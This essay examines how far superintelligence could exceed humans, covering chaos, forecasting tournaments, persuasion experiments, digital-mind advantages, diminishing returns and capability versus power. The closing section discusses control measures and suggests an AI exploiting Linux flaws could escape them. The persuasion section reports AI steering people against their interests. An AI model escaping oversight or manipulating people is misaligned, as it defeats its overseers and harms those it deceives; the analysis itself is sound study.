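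A superintelligence could not break this code, but it could still get the message by bribing the spy or stealing the list. Many other proved limits are similarly weak as arguments against superintelligence, because they rule out one way of reaching a goal but leave others open.

Physics also sets limits. Nothing travels faster than light, so a signal would take almost half a second to cross a computer the size of Jupiter. It could be very powerful, but its opposite sides could not work together as quickly as the parts of a human brain do. Genewein and colleagues caution that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing, upload human brains or restore the climate. Most of these limits still leave enormous room above human ability, and noise is a greater obstacle in everyday tasks.

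### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is the part of a prediction error that remains even when the forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information. Take a weighted coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Lower is better. If p is the true probability and q is the forecast, then:

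expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

For this coin the first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no forecaster can reduce it. Someone who always says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, someone who says 60% gets 0.22, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, gets 0.21. The person who says 60% is off by 10 percentage points but can improve their expected score by only 0.01.

The true probability in the formula depends on what the forecaster can find out. A forecaster with a camera that measured how each toss left the hand might predict many of them correctly, and the irreducible error would be much smaller. Some of what looks like noise is therefore missing information that a machine with better instruments could obtain, although chaos limits how much this helps.

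### Pinball and the weather

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* analyses a ball bouncing between three round disks on a frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between disks is 5 centimetres.

Suppose we don't know exactly where the ball is, and two possible paths lie a tiny distance d apart. The two paths strike a curved disk at slightly different angles, so they leave in slightly different directions and keep separating until the next collision. By then the distance between them is at least:

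(2L/R) × d = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by about five. An uncertainty the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and nobody can then predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Measuring the starting position five times more precisely extends the prediction by only about one bounce.

| Uncertainty at the start | Bounces until it reaches about 2 centimetres |
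|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

The measurement in the last row is a million times more precise than in the first, but this adds only about nine bounces to the prediction. Quantum mechanics prevents further progress, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. A superintelligence with excellent cameras might predict the eighth bounce better than we can, but it could not predict the twentieth.

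People still differ greatly in skill at real pinball. Professionals catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that return it safely, so it spends little time in the part of the table where nobody can predict its path. AI Impacts treats this as typical of chaotic systems, where people can often do better by avoiding the chaos.

Weather is the standard example of chaos outside games. Heninger and Johnson report that simulations have steadily improved at forecasting a few days ahead, but that after about 10 days they do worse than the historical average for the place and date. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and other meteorologists estimated that reducing errors in the starting measurements tenfold would extend forecasts by up to five days.

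A 2025 result makes it harder to treat two weeks as a fixed limit on useful weather forecasts. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, and got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. They chose the adjustments using weather that came later, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. Researchers also doubt that such models reproduce how very small disturbances grow.

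Chaos limits exact predictions more than useful ones. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than us at finding patterns like this, but they add that in some systems even the averages change unpredictably.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts these limits but argues that they would not stop a machine from outsmarting humanity. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests asking a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. An engineer can build a roof that withstands the next storm without knowing when it will come. So even strict limits on prediction don't imply strict limits on what a machine could achieve, unless the task is prediction itself.

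### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) apply the idea of irreducible error to human affairs. They think chess is unusual, and that people are already close to the limit on many tasks where others hope or fear that AI will far surpass them. Their two testable predictions are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and that it will not do so at persuading people to act against their own interests.

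A critical reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, treats both predictions as already false or soon to be false. Human forecasters now compete with machines several times a year, so neither side needs to argue from theory.

### Bots against professional forecasters

The best test comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs regular tournaments for AI systems, or "bots". From January to April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. It chose the bots by their results on the questions the professionals had not answered, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. On yes-or-no questions, each team's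 forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The score compares the probabilities that the two teams assigned to the actual outcome. Zero means they did equally well, and a negative number means the professionals did better. On yes-or-no questions, −20 means the professionals typically gave the correct answer about 22% more probability than the bots did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores up to the latest tournament.

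| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

By summer 2026 the difference was tiny compared with the variation from question to question (p = 0.935). Individual professionals kept more of an advantage. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Bots do better when combined, but only with other good bots. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.1.

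These tournaments are better evidence than tests on past events, where a model may already have seen the answer or may find it in a later article. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws on Metaculus's analyses, cites such leaks as a reason to distrust earlier papers that declared AI equal to the best forecasters.

### What ForecastBench adds

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites. Computers generate the rest from data such as share prices and conflict records. In November 2025 *AIA Forecaster* reported a system that equalled the superforecasters. By July 2026 several had done so, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company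 Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those given to newer systems, so the institute has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI keeps improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

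Another complication is that forecasters can see a recent market price before they answer the market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by copying that price.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
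| Copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Most AI systems that adjusted the market price made it less accurate. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly below the market, and none was demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest to beating it. On 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. Always answering 50% would have given 0.25, so the superforecasters had removed two-thirds of that error, and nobody knows how much of the remaining third could be removed.

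### Whether forecasting has a low ceiling

Some evidence suggests that current forecasts are not yet as accurate as they could be. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, *AIA Forecaster* did worse than the market consensus, but the average of the two did better than the consensus alone. The consensus must therefore not have reflected everything that was possible to know. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A forecaster who noticed such a bias could correct for it.

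Individual bots have also started to lead human competitors. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was first in the Summer Metaculus Cup with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621, and that AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a founder who says his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but people whose bots lost money have less reason to publicize their results.

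Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far in the most careful comparison, where the best bots together are about level with a team of professionals. But the bots would also be level for a while if they were about to overtake people. If forecasting has a low ceiling, the bots' score should stay near zero as the models behind them improve. The score rose by almost 19 points between the 2025 and spring 2026 tournaments, and then by only one point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. A few more tournaments should show whether the bots have reached a limit or are still improving.

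### Experiments on persuasion

The prediction about persuasion has been less accurate so far. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested it almost directly in an experiment with about 1,200 people. Some took an online quiz and earned more money for correct answers, while either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant tried to steer them by chat towards a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded.

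Quiz-takers went along with Claude about 68% of the time and with human persuaders about 60%. When persuaders pushed wrong answers, Claude reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points and humans by about 8. Claude was therefore better at getting people to act against their own interests, although the stakes were small. The human persuaders had no special training, so the result doesn't refute a prediction about trained people.

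Other experiments measured changes of opinion, which are easier to study but further from the prediction. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When the model had a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where one side did better. Without them, it had no clear advantage. A 2025 meta-analysis by Lukas Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

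Models can become more persuasive than this. In a study of nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that additional training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, though it often made the model's statements less accurate. Models may therefore have more room to become persuasive if they aren't required to be honest.

Heninger and Johnson suggest the ceiling might still be low because, if chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a machine could not reliably control what a particular person does. But a persuader doesn't need to predict anyone exactly. Raising the share of people who agree from 60% to 68% is enough to swing many elections, even if nobody can predict who will change their minds.

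### Room by type of task

The best humans are close to the best possible performance on some tasks and far below it on others. Where the limit is unknown, the last column gives either the lead that machines have already shown or the best available estimate.

| Type of task | Ceiling | Room above the best human |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | A draw | None |
| Draughts | A draw | Very little against strong opponents |
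| Chess endings with seven or fewer pieces | The best move in every position, from tables | None in simple endings, a lot in the longest |
| Chess | Unknown, probably a draw | About 700 rating points, on a rough estimate |
| Go | Unknown | Probably two stones or more |
| Sorting 1,000 names by comparison | At least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case | At most 5% |
| Matrix multiplication | An exponent of 9/4 | 0.12 in the exponent, until AI reached the limit |
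| Predicting pinball | About 12 bounces | A few bounces, with better instruments |
| Forecasting the weather on a given day | Probably about two weeks ahead | A few days beyond the simulations people used in 2023 |
| Forecasting world events | Unknown | No clear AI lead over a team of professionals by summer 2026 |
| Persuasion | Unknown | AI leads untrained people in some experiments; its lead over trained persuaders is unclear |
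| Mathematical research | Unknown | Enough for AI to prove conjectures that had defeated experts for decades |

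## What speed, copying and numbers add, and what limits their effect

A machine could outperform the best humans without having better ideas, either by having ordinary ideas much faster or by running as a million copies that work together. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, based on speed, number and quality.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

A speed superintelligence does whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a detailed copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes his claim that a copy running 10,000 times as fast as a brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that one running a million times as fast could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The second figure is about right, since eight hours at that speed equal 913 years of thinking without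 sleep.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system in many fields. Companies come closest to this today, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful than any current human group.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, just as people can do work that chimpanzees cannot. Deutsch thinks minds can differ only in speed and memory, so he would deny that a quality superintelligence is possible.

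*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, argues that speed is more versatile than number. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one would. Extra minds help when they can work on different parts of a job at the same time, but they lose some of the gain by having to communicate. A group's main advantage is its variety of knowledge and approaches, although one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

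Bostrom thought each form could eventually produce the other two. A system that was only fast could spend its extra time designing a better system.

### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow as computers improve. Some of these would help a system with only human-level ability much more than others would.

| Advantage | What it allows | Likely effect on a human-level system |
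|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Large for searching and summarising, smaller when understanding takes longer than reading |
| Processing speed | More thinking in the same time | Very large, unless the work involves waiting |
| Memory | Memorising much of the internet and keeping far more in mind at once | Large, and AI is already far ahead of people |
| Moving between computers | Switching to better hardware, perhaps in the middle of a task | Small by itself |
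| Exact copying | Any number of identical workers, including everything they have learned | Very large for work that divides into parts |
| Shared learning | Training every copy on what one copy experiences | Large when there are many copies |

Processing speed, memory and copying could each put a human-level system far above any person at suitable tasks. Copying is the least like anything people can do. A hospital with one outstanding surgeon needs years to train another, and may never find anyone as good. A developer could train one AI as a specialist, start a million copies, and stop them when demand fell.

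How many copies developers can run depends on computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, that multiplies "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people. The trend may not last that long. But even if spending stopped growing, they expect costs to fall about fourfold a year, so computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

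Copies have weaknesses that a human group of the same size would not have. They all make the same mistakes, so they can't correct one another by voting. A million copies of a median adult could answer many phone calls but would probably make little progress in mathematical research. Learning from other copies also has limits, because watching what another copy did doesn't always teach an AI what its own actions would cause.

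An AI's speed advantage over a person is also smaller than the raw speed of its computer parts suggests. According to Bostrom's chapter, these parts can be ten million times faster than neurons. But billions of neurons work at once, and a computer may need many steps to do what they do together.

### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with a large group of experts. They suggest a group of tens of thousands, comparable to a whole research field or a large corporation, who are well coordinated and spend ten years on a single problem using only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The system should reliably outperform this group and finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less.

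The restriction to 2010 is needed because people become more capable as their tools improve. A group with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no machine could outperform the group.

An AI could come close to this standard through speed and number alone. Suppose the group has 20,000 experts who would each work for ten years, or 200,000 years in total. If an AI equalled one expert, 20,000 copies thinking ten times as fast could do the same amount of thinking in a year. If the copies coordinated as well as the experts and never had to wait for anything, they would match the group's result, and more copies might surpass it.

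Nobody can run this comparison, because it would mean taking modern tools away from thousands of experts for a decade. The nearest evidence comes from problems that specialists had already failed to solve for many years, such as the local smoothing conjecture. But far fewer than 20,000 people worked on that conjecture, and the definition requires the same superiority at virtually all tasks.

The report also discusses a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference. This could be much harder to meet, because people who use AI well might keep contributing for a long time.

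### The AI Futures Project's bar

The AI Futures Project instead compares AI with individuals, and requires AI's lead over the best humans to be twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. The group's formula shows that its phrase "2x greater" means twice as large, rather than three times as large.

A footnote specifies that the AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at that level, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The "median professional" is the hypothetical person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained professionally for the job. This definition keeps the bar from depending on how many people enter a profession and how talented they are.

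The human tiers on the Epoch-type scale, which rest on only a few scores each, show how such a definition works in practice. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts the domain expert at 2.54 and the top performer at 4.53. If the domain expert stands in for the median professional, the gap is 1.99, and superintelligence begins at:

4.53 + 2 × 1.99 = 8.51

For comparison, GPT-6 Astra is at roughly 3.6. Using the skilled generalist, at 1.54, as the median professional would raise the bar to 10.51.

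The result depends heavily on the unit used to measure ability. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, equal steps in capability multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The odds themselves and the percentage of correct answers are equally reasonable units. The table applies the definition in all three units to a typical benchmark on which the expert scores 50%. The dates come from extending the straight line behind the October 2027 projection for top performers.

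| Unit | Expert | Top performer | Superintelligence | Score it needs on the benchmark | Date on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the scale | 2.54 | 4.53 | 8.51 | 99.7% | August 2032 |
| Odds of a correct answer | 1 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% | About the end of 2028 |
| Percentage correct | 50% | 88% | 164% | Impossible | Never |

Each row uses the same people, scores and definition, but the dates differ by more than three years, and one threshold is impossible to reach. Lewis thinks that odds are a meaningful unit in games, where doubling them means the same thing against any opponent, but that nobody has such a unit for capability in general.

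The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by converting ability into rank before measuring the gap, because stretching a scale doesn't change anyone's rank. But a superintelligence would outrank everyone who has ever lived, so the method requires a guess about how human ability would be distributed among vastly more people than have existed. The threshold also rises with the size of the population. If the best human is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the AI needs to be 14.3 standard deviations above the median instead of 9.3.

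The two organisations' bars can also conflict. On the same scale, a committee of domain experts is at 2.97, only slightly above a single expert and far below a top performer. Teamwork helps little with short test questions but a lot with a ten-year project. An AI could therefore far surpass the best individuals at short questions and still lose to a large organisation at a long project.

### The November 2026 forecast

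In the November 2026 update that sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI could automate all white-collar work but still fall short of the group's definition of superintelligence, which requires a large lead over the best experts.

In the group's earlier work, from December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year after AI could do all of a leading developer's coding, and a 60% chance within three years.

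There are reasons to treat the new forecast cautiously. Less than three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. The group has also overestimated the speed of progress before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's scenario *AI 2027*. By July 2026 the figure was about 75%.

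Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

### Waiting for experiments

All these forecasts depend on how much faster thinking speeds up a whole project. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

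overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which eight are thinking and two are waiting for experiments.

| Speed of thinking | Time for the project | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 times | 2.8 years | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 2.1 years | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 2 years | 5 |

If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even unlimited thinking speed makes the project only five times faster. For the tenfold speedup that Genewein and colleagues suggest, waiting would have to take up less than 10% of the original time. They list this delay among the fundamental limits, except where a simulation is accurate enough to replace the experiment. Building things also takes time, energy and materials.

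But the waiting time can be shortened. Researchers with enough equipment could run independent experiments at the same time, and better researchers would need fewer of them. If an AI chose its experiments well enough to cut the waiting from two years to one, the limit on the overall speedup would rise from five times to ten. Faster thinking alone would not raise the limit, because it doesn't reduce the number of experiments needed or the time each one takes.

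Computing power also limits AI research, because experiments on new models need a lot of it. In the AI Futures Project's model, better coding therefore helps less and less over time, and most of any rapid acceleration comes from research taste, the ability to get more out of each experiment. Lifland expects developers with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs less computing power.

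### Ideas that get harder to find

Even when nobody has to wait, each advance may take more work than the one before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the number of researchers in various fields with the progress they made. It found that the research effort behind computer chips had increased eighteenfold, and that research effort across the US economy has to double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

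Under *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, describes how publishable research in the field became harder. The experiments that won a Nobel Prize were fairly simple. The commenter had done one of the simple experiments, but nobody could publish it again. A few years after the prize-winning work, a publishable result could require stacking flawless sheets of different materials, attaching wires at exact points and then destroying the surface underneath.

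As a rough calculation, suppose AI multiplied research effort by 1,000 overnight, effort stayed at that level, and research never had to wait for experiments. If every 13 years' worth of progress at today's pace makes further progress twice as hard, the first 65 years' worth would take about seven months. Reaching 130 years' worth would take 19 years in total, and by then progress would have slowed to today's pace.

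But effort might keep growing. If it grew tenfold a year, as effective compute has, it would double every 3.6 months instead of every 13 years. On the same assumptions, that could sustain progress at about 43 times the ordinary pace for as long as the growth lasted. So progress could be very fast for a long period even if ideas get much harder to find.

Factors other than difficulty may also contribute. Another commenter counted significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames the way science is organised, which leaves scientists able to read only a small fraction of what others publish. His count is weak evidence because it depends on which advances people remember as significant. But if he is right, AI systems that read quickly and share what they learn could solve much of the problem.

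### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses diminishing returns to argue against the idea that self-improving AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people. He says that good ideas become harder to find, that any one bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that computing power and energy are finite. He adds that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, but what computers can do has grown much more slowly as a result. Chess programs, for example, improved at a fairly steady rate of about 45 rating points a year.

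Again, whether that is slow depends on the unit, since 45 points a year multiplies the odds of winning by ten about every nine years. The more important reply is that AI research can feed back into itself. When AI systems that do research make AI more efficient, the same computers can run more of them, or better ones, whereas human researchers who design a better chip don't immediately add more human researchers.

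This feedback accelerates progress only if it outpaces the growing difficulty. Suppose the first doubling of AI's contribution to research takes a year, and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. If b is 0.7, as in the group's older *AI 2027* model, ten doublings take 3.2 years and multiply the contribution by about 1,000. If b is 1.2, the December 2025 model's central estimate for gains in research taste alone, ten doublings take 26 years. b was below 0.7 in 17% of that model's simulations.

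Thorstad is right that acceleration can't be taken for granted, and Genewein and colleagues expect real growth to level off at some unknown point. But growth that slows down can still raise machine ability a long way before it levels off. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger against growth that keeps accelerating than against the claim that machines will far surpass the best humans.

### Capability and power

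In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who worry about superintelligence should pay more attention to power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Knowledge and technology have given modern people far more power than prehistoric people had, though their brains are much the same. A highly capable AI could have little power if it controlled no money, machines or institutions, and people could limit what it controls without making it less capable.

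They suggest doing this with methods from computer security and other industries, such as monitoring systems, requiring approval for important actions, and giving each program only the permissions it needs. They also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, because organisations take years to change how they work. A million copies of an excellent engineer would still need a site, a budget and planning permission to build a bridge.

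One reply is that people will voluntarily hand over power to AI. If a company that lets AI act without approval can respond in seconds, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and the cost of accidents to discourage this. Their expectation is more plausible for bridge engineering than for financial trading or cyber-defence, where a slow response can be useless.

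A more serious objection is that some capabilities are themselves ways to gain power. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, which runs much of the internet, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw let a program with limited permissions gain more. An AI that could exploit such flaws might escape the restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The same ability helps defenders if they find and repair the flaws first.
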